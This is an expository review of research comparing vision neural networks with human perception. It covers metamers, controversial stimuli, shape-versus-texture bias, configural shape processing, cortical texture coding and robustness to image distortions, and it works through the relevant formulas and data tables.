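Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to the other networks to test whether the late metamers reveal a way of seeing that networks share and people lack. The 28 other networks mostly failed to recognise late metamers from a standard ResNet50, even though ResNet50 itself responded to them as it did to ordinary photographs. Across 219 layers of the vision networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised.

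Each network therefore seems to have invariances of its own, on top of those it needs for the task. Other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that this training removes some of the network-specific invariances. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this with a search that has to satisfy several networks at once, switching between them every few steps. The search can produce natural-looking, recognisable metamers even for late layers, because an image that depends on one network's own invariances will fail to match the others. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar pattern for the pixel changes to which networks are most sensitive. These changes don't carry over between standard networks, but they do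 so more readily between robust ones.

This makes the bee a poor comparison for late metamers. Bees see flowers as other bees do, but when one network classifies an image of static as a bear, almost no person or other network does.

### How much depends on the search

A layer may have an enormous number of metamers for one photograph, and a search finds only a few of them. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* that the choice of search can determine whether a network's invariances appear to match people's. They compared three kinds of search. The first looks only for a matching response, as Feather and colleagues did. The second also favors smooth, natural-looking images. The third instead favors images that look as different from the photograph as possible, using a separate network to estimate how different they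 would look to a person.

People judged whether each image from the plain search looked more like the original photograph or the noise the search had started from. They chose the photograph 5 per cent of the time for a standard ResNet50 and 99.5 per cent for an adversarially trained one. This task is easier than naming an object after a brief glance, which may be why the robust network did better here than in Feather and colleagues' experiment. The search that favoured natural-looking images recovered some of the photograph's colours and patterns even for the standard network. For every network, including the robust one, the hostile search found images that looked nothing like the photograph. Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks because the other two bias the result in a chosen direction.

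Feather and colleagues also tried rewarding smooth images during the search for metamers. This made a standard network's metamers more recognisable, but still less so than those of an adversarially trained network. They consider such rewards irrelevant, because the search then adds information about natural images that the network itself may not contain.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a search that works without gradients. For late layers of standard networks, it found images that were further from the original photograph than metamers are, yet other networks recognised them far more often, even though the search has no preference for natural images. Late layers evidently have some invariances that other networks share and many that they don't. Feather and colleagues showed that unrecognisable metamers exist and are easy to find, but nobody knows what share of all metamers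 they make up.

### Making two networks disagree

Different networks can also be tested against one another, but ordinary photographs are not enough for this. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) gives an example of why. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could learn to separate pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, and on ordinary photographs its answers would look the same as those of a person who looked at the animals.

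Golan and colleagues therefore searched for controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks confidently put in different categories. Both networks can't be right, so people's answers must count against at least one of them. To search for an image that network A reads as a 7 and network B as a 3, the program tries to raise this score:

c = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7, and so on. Golan and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each digit, so a network could also assign high probabilities to several digits or to none. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.10 to 7, the four terms are 0.95, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.90, and the score is 0.90. If both networks classify the image as a 7, B's low probability for 3 makes the score close to zero. The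 researchers counted a search as successful when the score reached 0.75.

The first experiment compared nine models on handwritten digits, using 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary ones. Thirty people rated how likely each image was to contain each of the ten digits, and could reject all ten. A second experiment, with 60 people, compared seven models on the ten categories of CIFAR-10.

When both models were standard classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, like fooling images. Training one classifier on pictures of things other than digits did not prevent this. The results changed when one model was generative, meaning that it learns what images of each category look like, not just how to tell the categories apart. The best model of digits, Analysis by Synthesis, estimates for each digit how probable the image would be if it showed that digit. When it disagreed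 with a standard classifier, people could almost always see a digit, and that digit matched the generative model's classification.

That result is relevant to Nguyen and colleagues' suspicion that a model that also learned the probability of images would be less confident about nonsense. Golan and colleagues could test this only on small, simple images, because the digit model does not work well even on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a single network trained both to label images and to estimate their probability predicted people's ratings best overall, but on the controversial images alone it was not significantly better than adversarially trained classifiers.

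Other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings far better than any model did. On ordinary images, some standard classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the generative and hybrid models. A correct model of human recognition should have predicted them best on both kinds of images. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", though some are less wrong than others.

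### Four robust classifiers and 1,008 disputed images

A meaningless image is an awkward test of where a classifier draws the line between a lion and a truck, since standard training doesn't teach it to separate objects from non-objects. Reznik and colleagues wanted images that two classifiers would label differently but in which people would see an object, so they searched the pictures that BigGAN, a network that generates images in the style of ImageNet, could produce. The search adjusted 130 numbers, two for the mixture of the two disputed categories and 128 for everything else about the picture. In each round, the program tried 22 settings of these numbers, then moved towards the ones that made the classifiers disagree most.

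For a first classifier f with target category A and a second classifier g with target category B, the program tried to minimise

L = −log f(A) − log g(B)

If each classifier gives its own target a probability of 0.9, L is 0.21. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, L is 4.6, so the program can't succeed by raising only one of the probabilities.

The four classifiers were the adversarially trained ResNet-101, ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which form six pairs. There were eight categories, including lion, golden retriever, race car and garbage truck, so the two classifiers in a pair could be assigned different labels in 56 ways. Reznik and colleagues kept three images for each combination of classifier pair and labels, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 images with no time limit, which gave ten judgements per image. For each image, they chose between the two classifiers' labels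 and reported whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

On the images designed to divide it from another classifier, each of the four matched people's choices about half the time:

| Classifier | Agreement with people (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 49.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.6 |

The majority vote of the nine other people who saw the same image predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. People therefore mostly agreed about what these odd pictures showed, but their agreement alone does not establish that robust classifiers predict what people see no better than chance.

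### Why the average had to be 50 per cent

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose ResNet-101 labels an image a lion and Swin-L labels it a garbage truck. If eight of the ten people choose the lion, ResNet-101 matches eight answers and Swin-L matches two. Every answer agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers, so their percentages always add up to 100. Each classifier takes part in three of the six pairs, so the average over all four has to be almost exactly 50 per cent whatever people answer. The four figures in the table do average 50.0.

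Reznik and colleagues note in their supplement that the two percentages in each pair add up to 100. They also argue that the way the images were built did not force any particular classifier to score near 50 per cent. To support this, they simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's probabilities, with some added variation. That classifier then scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent on its own disputed images, depending on which of the four classifiers they used.

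This is right for one classifier at a time, but all four could not have approached the human figure together. If one had scored 86 per cent, the other three would have averaged about 38. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four correctly accounts for people's choices, and that none is clearly closer to people than the others. The split within individual pairs ranged from 42.1 to 57.9 per cent, and no pair differed significantly from an even split.

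The result can't show how large the gap between classifiers and people is. Four classifiers that shared people's categories almost everywhere, but each made a few errors of its own, would also score about 50 per cent. The search would find those errors, and people would agree with whichever classifier was not making one. For the same reason, two follow-up analyses can't show the size of the gap either. In those, agreement stayed near 50 per cent even for images on which all ten people agreed and for answers that people gave with certainty. The analyses do rule out the possibility that one classifier clearly matched people best but confused participants' answers obscured it.

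### Classifiers that did not help make the images

A classifier that wasn't used to make an image could agree with people about it as often as people agree with one another. Reznik and colleagues first tested each of the four classifiers on the images designed to make the other three disagree, and agreement with people rose to between 64.6 and 72.0 per cent. They then tested another 17 robust classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard on all 1,008 images, leaving out close relatives of the original four.

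These 17 classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time on average, and the best reached 73.2 per cent. Two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. The difference of 14 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 11.9 to 16.0. Guessing would give 50 per cent agreement, so the classifiers' average was a little over half as far above chance as people's. Neither larger classifiers nor more robust ones agreed with people significantly more often.

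This is much better evidence of a gap, because the method did not guarantee the result. It probably still overstates the gap for ordinary photographs. The researchers selected images that robust classifiers disagreed about, but did not search for images that people would disagree about. Many of the 17 also have designs similar to one of the original four.

The classifiers agreed with one another only 67.2 per cent of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. They don't share their own way of classifying these pictures, which fits what Feather and colleagues found with metamers. Dujmović and colleagues did find fooling images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike and people did not, but they had selected those images for agreement among networks.

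### What optimised images can say about ordinary vision

One view is that these images reveal very little about how well networks see. People don't encounter metamers outside a laboratory, and networks often agree well with people about natural images. Training fixes a network's behaviour on photographs but leaves much of its behaviour on other images open, so two systems can solve the same task and differ on strange inputs without either being defective. People might also have private invariances. Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015 that each person may have peculiar weaknesses that stay hidden because no one can search a human brain for them as they can a network. If so, these experiments compare a network's performance on images chosen to expose its weaknesses with people's ordinary performance.

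Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design greatly reduced their networks' private invariances, so a recognition system need not have so many. But no network in their study got rid of them entirely, and the result doesn't show that people have avoided them.

The other answer is that strange images are needed because ordinary ones hide the difference. The network that recognises cameras instead of pets would pass any test made of typical photographs but would misclassify a wolf photographed with a phone.

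Images optimised on a network can also change how people categorise them. In Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), the largest changes designed on a robust network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90 per cent of the time. When the changes targeted one of the nine available categories, people chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. The changes typically had to be about twice as large to alter people's answers as to alter a similar network's.

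Robust networks can pass that test and still disagree with people about Reznik and colleagues' images. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only for images close to its training photographs, so it doesn't directly teach the network where to draw the line between lions and trucks in images that differ more. Invariances that people don't share matter less in a network that only has to label ordinary photographs than in one that neuroscientists use as a model of human vision.

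## Objects with the shape of one thing and the texture of another

A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and the texture of its fur, so a network that labels it correctly could be using either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) made images that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. Their best-known example is a cat with the skin of an elephant. People see a cat with odd skin, but ResNet-50, a standard convolutional neural network (CNN), assigned a probability of 63.9 per cent to "Indian elephant", 26.4 per cent to "indri", a kind of lemur, and 9.6 per cent to "black swan". That left about 0.1 per cent for all other labels, including every kind of cat.

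This contradicted the usual view that these networks recognise objects by their shape. It also offered a simple explanation of how a network could match people on photographs and still see differently. A network that recognises cats by their fur will do well on photographs, since nearly all cats have fur, but badly on line drawings.

### Scoring the conflict

The images come from a method called neural style transfer, which describes a texture by statistics that ignore position. A trained network processes a picture of elephant skin, and a program records how strongly each pair of features in a layer occurs together:

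G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) · F_j(p)

F_i(p) is the activity of feature i at position p. The sum runs over all positions, so moving the features around together leaves G unchanged. The program then adjusts a new image until its G matches that of the elephant skin and the activity it produces at each position in a deeper layer matches that of the cat photograph. The new image has the cat's outline, with elephant skin inside and around it.

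The full test uses 16 categories and 1,200 images with conflicting cues. People see each image briefly and click one of 16 icons. An answer counts as a shape answer if it names the category that supplied the shape, and as a texture answer if it names the one that supplied the texture. The score is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers, so a network that gives 20 shape answers, 60 texture answers and 20 other answers has a shape bias of 25 per cent. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) report in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that people have a shape bias of about 95 per cent, while networks such as ResNet-50 typically favour texture on 70 to 80 per cent of trials.

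The score leaves out the 20 other answers, and they can hide a great deal. Here are three imaginary networks, each tested on 100 images:

| Network | Shape answers | Texture answers | Other answers | Shape bias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 20 | 25 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 80 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 75 | 80 |

Networks A and B have the same shape bias, though B fails to recognise either cue in most of the images. Network C recognises as many shapes as A but has a shape bias of 80 per cent because it recognises so few textures. A network's shape bias can therefore rise without the network getting any better at recognising shapes, which is Doshi and colleagues' main complaint about the score.

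### Recognising objects from small patches

Other work from the same period suggested that networks make little use of overall shape. Baker and colleagues (2018) found that networks could use some local features of shape, such as the angles between neighbouring edges. They found no sensitivity to how those edges were arranged across the whole object, and no sign that the networks treated an object's outline differently from the edges inside it.

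In 2019, Brendel and Bethge built networks called BagNets that can't use overall shape. A BagNet computes the evidence for each label separately in every small patch of the image and averages over the patches. The average doesn't depend on where a patch lies, so the network can't check that the ears are above the eyes. Doshi and colleagues report that a BagNet's first guess is right for 41.4 per cent of ImageNet images with patches 9 pixels wide, 55.1 per cent with 17 pixels and 61.3 per cent with 33. A patch 33 pixels wide covers about 2 per cent of a standard input image.

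Small patches evidently contain enough information to sort most ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. But a BagNet is designed to rely on patches, so its success doesn't prove that an ordinary network relies on them too.

How well networks can classify images from small patches also depends on the data set. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* compared three data sets by scrambling features and by varying how much of the image each unit could use. Networks could classify a set of animal photographs from local texture alone, but they had to combine distant features to classify a set of sketches. ImageNet fell in between, perhaps because networks can use texture for animals but need something else for manufactured objects.

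### Changing the preference through training

Geirhos and Michaelis also trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had replaced the original textures with unrelated ones. A cat might have the brushwork of a landscape painting but still be labeled "cat". Because texture no longer predicted the label, the same architecture learned to rely on shape.

A preference for texture is not built into convolutional networks. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced it mainly to the training objective and to augmentation, the practice of altering training images, for example by blurring them. Architecture mattered less. Networks that classify by texture may still hold information about shape in their intermediate layers, so the preference doesn't prove that they cannot detect shape.

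Larger models came much closer to people in their reliance on shape. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported a shape bias of 87 per cent for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. Lu and colleagues (2025) reported a stronger reliance on shape than anyone had found before, without scaling up the model. They trained networks on images that improved in the same order as human vision, which is blurred, low in contrast and poor in colour at birth and matures over years.

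These results rule out any general claim that neural networks rely more on texture than on shape, but they don't show whether a network with a high shape bias sees shapes as people do. Training on stylised images, for instance, did not help people recognise the model metamers from a network's late layers.

### Problems with the images and the buttons

The most direct attack on the original finding is Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They make three criticisms of the method:

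- The "texture" contains more than texture. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of contour, as in an image of a boat filled with the texture of a chair.
- The texture covers the background as well as the object. A convolutional network pools evidence from the whole image, so the texture has far more area in which to register.
- The icons that people clicked were silhouettes. Someone unsure what to do could simply match the shape in the image to the shape on a button.

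Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of the background by giving 86 networks a version of the images with texture only inside the object's outline. Shape bias rose substantially across a broad range of the networks. For ordinary networks, the rise was as large as the one that stylised training produces on the original images. Removing the background texture can't have taught a network anything about shape, so the test partly measures how much texture is in the picture.

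People's shape bias of 95 per cent must partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognise, since nobody can choose a texture they don't recognise. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim et al. (2026) measured how well people could identify each cue in the cue-conflict images. People identified 78 per cent of the shapes and 42 per cent of the textures. On a new set of images that Kim et al. designed for the purpose, they identified 99 per cent of the shapes and 87 per cent of the textures.

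This weakens the claim that people prefer shape as strongly as the score implies. People and networks still differ, however, since ResNet-50 classifies most of the same images by texture. It can label an image "elephant" from a patch of elephant skin that people find hard to recognize.

### Taking away one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object that the test shows only which cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict, whereas in an ordinary photograph both indicate the same object. A network might follow texture in a conflicting image because it stands out, and still depend on shape to recognise a normal cat. Burgert and colleagues call this dependence "reliance", and measure it by weakening one cue and seeing how much accuracy falls.

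They started with 800 photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories, most of them chosen because a ResNet-50 had labelled them with high confidence. They then altered the photographs in four ways:

1. Cutting the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the squares, which disrupts the overall shape.
2. Doing the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of a head.
3. Applying a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour. It smooths away fine texture but largely preserves edges.
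4. Removing colour.

Twenty people each saw one version of every photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern. They chose among written category names instead of icons, and could answer "not clear". The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained after each change. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and DeiT and CLIP ViT are vision transformers. CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions.

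| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| CLIP ViT | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

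The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy when fine texture was removed from the images, but only 28 per cent when the images were cut into small squares and shuffled. If it had recognised objects by texture alone, shuffling should have done little harm, because each small square keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

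ResNet-50 correctly labelled only about 26 per cent of the photographs shuffled in the 6 by 6 grid, although the squares were about 37 pixels wide, slightly larger than the patches of the best BagNet. Small patches contain enough information to do much better, so an ordinary network evidently does not work like a BagNet. Shuffling may exaggerate the difference, because it creates false edges where unrelated squares meet.

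The claim in the title of Burgert and colleagues' paper is about which missing cue lowers a given network's accuracy most. Compared with people, the basic ResNet-50 does rely on texture. Smoothing the images lowered its accuracy by about 20 per cent and people's by 2 per cent. But every other change also lowered its accuracy more than people's, so the network's problem seems to be less a special reliance on texture than a general lack of other cues to use when one is missing.

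Training makes a large difference here too. With a modern training method, the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the small squares. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, since modern training often includes pictures with pieces cut out. CLIP came within about three percentage points of people in every column. This is one of the better results for convergence, at least for this kind of damage.

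The training data also affect which features a network relies on. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on medical and aerial images. The networks depended heavily on colour for most of the medical sets, and for the aerial images they depended much more on texture than networks trained on ordinary photographs do. Fields and residential areas look like textures from above, so it makes sense to rely on texture there.

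### Whether the damage was equal

Comparing losses in this way assumes that the experimenters removed as much texture as shape, but by Burgert and colleagues' own measurements they removed less texture. A bilateral filter with nearly the same settings left about 52 per cent of an image's texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18 per cent of its shape. A network's performance could drop more under the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more shape than the filter removes texture.

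Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that such measurements can't settle the matter. Moving a picture of a cat five pixels sideways sharply lowers its shape score, because the edges no longer line up with the original, even though the cat is still easy to recognize. The researchers wanted a scale for how much an alteration reduces the differences between categories.

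To build it, they divided each image into 21 overlapping regions of three sizes and measured the strength of coarse and fine patterns in each, using fixed formulas instead of a trained network. From the unaltered images, they worked out which combinations of these measurements best separate the 16 categories. They then compared the spread between categories, S_B, with the spread within them, S_W:

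J = S_B / S_W

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

The Semantic Degradation Index (SDI) measures the fraction of the separation between categories that an alteration removes. If the separation, J, is 6 for the original photographs and 4.5 after blurring, the SDI is 1 − 4.5/6, or 0.25. Jiang and colleagues varied the strength of each alteration and compared a network's losses at similar SDI values.

At similar values of SDI, all five of the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy when texture was suppressed than when shape was. Burgert and colleagues had found the opposite.

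The reversal is less decisive than it seems, because Jiang and colleagues also used different alterations. They replaced the bilateral filter with an ordinary blur, and the shuffle with a smooth warping that bends the picture without cutting it. At one representative setting of each, before any matching, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. ResNet-50, for example, kept 64 per cent of its accuracy after blurring and 72 per cent after warping. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from the choice of alterations rather than the new scale.

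Blur is also a poor way to isolate the effect of texture, because it also removes shape. Burgert and colleagues found that the same blur left 35 per cent of the texture and 66 per cent of the shape, whereas the bilateral filter left 80 per cent of the shape. Some of the accuracy that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture might have depended on the edges that blurring weakened.

The index relies on the assumption that the fixed measurements lose information at about the same rate as whatever the networks use. Three other measures of how far apart the categories lie gave broadly similar trends. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion depends on the alterations, models, images and measurements they chose.

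Nobody yet knows whether a standard convolutional network relies more on shape or on texture in ordinary photographs. The answer depends on how researchers remove each, and it may be impossible to remove one without affecting the other. Jiang and colleagues found that vision transformers generally kept more accuracy than convolutional networks under both blur and warping. They did not test people on the altered images, so their results don't show whether people rely on texture less than the networks do.

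### The same pieces arranged as two animals

Doshi and colleagues avoided pitting shape against texture by holding texture constant. They made pairs of pictures in which both pictures used the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A system that registers only the pieces, not their arrangement, gets the same evidence from both.

The pictures come from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little noise at each step, guided by a written description. At every step, the program computes a correction that makes the current image look more like a wolf. It also rearranges the image's pieces and computes a correction that makes the rearranged image look more like an elephant. It then puts the pieces of the second correction back in their original order and applies the sum of the two corrections. After many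 steps, the image looks like a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

There are 72 pairs, showing nine kinds of animal. A network's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it labels both pictures correctly. Random guessing would score about 1.2 per cent, or 1 in 81. A network that ignored the arrangement would give both pictures the same label and score zero. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise just because a network gets worse at recognising texture.

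Of the models in the table, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All figures are percentages.

| Model | ImageNet top-1 accuracy | Both animals correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 41.4 | 2.8 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 55.1 | 1.4 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained with labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
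| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1 | 61.1 |

The ViT-B/16 trained with labels and the SigLIP model have similar designs and are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but SigLIP recognises more than three times as many pairs. Here again, networks with equal accuracy on photographs differ greatly in method. ResNet-50 scored 16.7 per cent, while the best of the 86 models came close to people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds.

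A network might in principle identify each animal from the new junctions where pieces meet, without taking in the whole animal. The BagNets provide a check on this because their patches can straddle those junctions, and they still scored close to chance.

Across the 86 models, shape bias and the configural score had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in the other. Three methods raised shape bias a good deal but barely changed the configural score: stylised training, adversarial training, and silencing all but the most active units in each layer. Heat maps of a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images still highlighted small, richly textured fragments instead of the whole object. Such training may therefore teach a network to ignore unreliable textures without teaching it how the parts of an object fit together.

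A network could also score low simply because the pictures are unfamiliar. They imitate paintings on a grey background, and a network trained only on ImageNet photographs has seen few of those, whereas SigLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures. Doshi and colleagues' other analyses suggest that unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the low scores. They compared how similarly a network's last layer responded to pictures with the same pieces and to pictures of the same animal. In ResNet-50, sharing pieces mattered most. In EVA-CLIP, another model trained on images and text, pictures of the same animal produced the most similar responses, and sharing pieces made no difference.

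DINOv2 evidently combines the pieces in its middle layers by relating parts that lie far apart, which a BagNet can't do. A vision transformer passes information between patches, and an experimenter can block particular exchanges. Limiting each patch in a middle layer to neighbours one or two patches away sharply reduced the configural score. Blocking only those neighbours, and leaving the distant patches available, had little or no effect.

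Baker and colleagues' finding that networks are insensitive to overall shape holds for many networks of its time, but not for the best recent ones. Networks with higher configural scores also rely less on the background and are more robust to noise. The configural score predicts both traits better than shape bias does.

### Texture in the visual cortex

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, give a reason to doubt the assumption, made in most of this debate, that recognising objects by texture is foreign to human vision. They compared natural pictures of objects with synthetic ones that contained similar features in scrambled arrangements. People are very good at noticing such scrambling. Some regions of the visual cortex respond selectively to categories such as faces, and scientists widely believe that these regions underlie object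 perception. If they do, their activity should differ between the natural and the scrambled pictures.

Jagadeesh and Gardner found instead that activity in these regions distinguished one category from another, but not an object from its scrambled counterpart. The regions had seemed to represent whole objects, but they represented something more like a collection of the objects' features, much as a convolutional network does.

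*Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, at the end of the ventral stream, as the animals viewed new objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. The cells carried information about both shape and texture, but texture was easier to read out. The researchers then used the recorded responses to choose which of two images better matched a third. These choices consistently favoured an image with the same texture over one with the same shape, about as strongly as networks' choices did.

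People can make some use of scrambled features when they have nothing else to go on. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* reports that observers could sort some object categories better than chance from the simplest texture-like images in the experiment. They did best with broad categories, natural objects and colour images.

A preference for texture in a network's answers is therefore weak evidence that its features are alien. The network may differ more from people in how it uses those features. People notice when an object's parts are in the wrong places, so some part of the brain must use their arrangement, and the macaque study suggests that this may happen beyond IT. On this reading, a standard convolutional network resembles an earlier part of human vision but lacks a later one.

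The cortex may be more sensitive to arrangement than these experiments imply. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a search for images that make neurons respond strongly, using one image generator that tends to produce texture-like pictures and another that tends to produce more object-like ones. Responses shifted gradually in favour of the object-like generator along the ventral stream. The generators also differ in design and training, so it is not yet clear which property of the object-like pictures the later neurons respond to.

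## Distorted photographs

Tests of shape and texture weaken a cue the experimenter has chosen. Noise, blur and poor contrast damage a photograph less selectively, and every observer must cope with them outside the laboratory. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three ImageNet-trained networks (VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152), using photographs degraded in twelve ways. People gave 82,880 answers, each a choice among 16 categories. Most of the twelve experiments had five or six participants.

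The networks did about as well as people on photographs that were turned grey or had each colour replaced with its opposite. People did better on the other ten kinds of distortion, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for others, including noise, blur and rotation. As the photographs became harder to make out, people still spread their answers fairly evenly over the 16 categories, but the networks concentrated theirs on a few. ResNet-152, for example, labelled almost all very noisy photographs as bottles.

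### Learning one kind of noise at a time

A network might fail on noisy photographs because its training included none. Geirhos and colleagues therefore trained new networks, almost identical in design to ResNet-50, on distorted photographs. Each network trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, so neither the design nor the training method prevented good performance.

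But the skill did not carry over to other distortions. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance (6.25 per cent with 16 categories) on the other. Two other networks learned eight distortions at once and did well on all eight, but scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the kind of noise left out of their training. A network trained on that noise scored over 70 per cent.

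People had not practised on most of these distortions either. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, someone who has never been in a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. This difference between people and networks is some of the best evidence for the view that networks imitate human vision only on familiar pictures. But it comes from networks trained on about a million photographs or fewer, and later networks were trained on hundreds of times as many.

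### Learning from many more photographs

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets repeated the earlier kinds of degradation. The other five were sketches, silhouettes, outlines, photographs redone in the style of a painting, and images with conflicting shape and texture. Ninety people gave 85,120 answers, again seeing each image for only 200 milliseconds.

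The best networks now matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images did better than people on average over all 17 sets, and Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million, beat them by a wide margin. The amount of training data had a larger effect than any other factor the researchers examined. Standard convolutional networks trained on 14 million to 940 million images did better than a vision transformer trained on one million.

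Other changes to training helped less. Networks trained without labels were mostly no more robust than ordinary ones. Adversarial training did harm. The more strongly it protected a network against tiny optimised changes, the worse the network performed on photographs with random noise and similar damage, and rotating the photograph a quarter turn reduced accuracy by 50 per cent. These networks had a stronger shape bias than nearly all the others, so a preference for shape does not guarantee robustness.

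Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might have done better if they had seen the images for longer. The networks had surpassed what people can recognise at a glance. Even so, a network that only worked on familiar pictures should not have done this well on distorted ones, unless those had become familiar too.

### Counting shared errors

The 2018 experiments could not show whether people and networks failed on the same photographs, because different participants saw different images. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues showed several people the same images, so they could compare errors on each one.

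Their measure, error consistency, is

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the observed agreement, the share of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement, p_exp, is the share on which they would agree by chance if their errors were unrelated. It depends only on their accuracies, a and b:

p_exp = a · b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose two observers are each right on 80 per cent of images. By chance alone, they would both be right on 64 per cent and both wrong on 4 per cent, so the expected agreement, p_exp, is 68 per cent. If they agree on 84 per cent, the error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. In a set of 100 images, each observer misses 20. They would share 4 of those errors by chance, and all 20 if they failed on the same images. With 84 per cent agreement they share 12, halfway between 4 and 20.

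The name "error consistency" seems slightly wrong, because the measure also counts agreement on correct answers. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) defends the name because people and networks are usually right, which makes their few errors the most informative part of the comparison. The measure also ignores which wrong label each observer chose. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a truck, the measure still counts this as agreement, since both were wrong.

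In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) explain that a score of 0.5 between two equally accurate observers is what would result if one copied the other's answers half the time and answered independently the rest of the time.

The score is harder to interpret when the person and the network differ in accuracy. Suppose a person is right on 80 of 100 images and a network on 95. Even if the person misses all five images that the network misses, the two agree on only 85. Chance agreement is 77 per cent, so the highest possible score is (0.85 − 0.77) / 0.23, or about 0.35. A low score may therefore result solely from the network's higher accuracy.

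### Where the errors match and where they do not

Networks trained on more data did not always make errors more like people's. On 12 of the 17 image sets, Geirhos and colleagues found that people's errors matched one another's much more closely than networks' errors matched people's, and the more robust networks were no closer. Networks had also overtaken people in accuracy on these 12 sets. People were still more accurate on the other five (sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred photographs and conflicting images), where a network's accuracy predicted almost perfectly how closely its errors matched people's.

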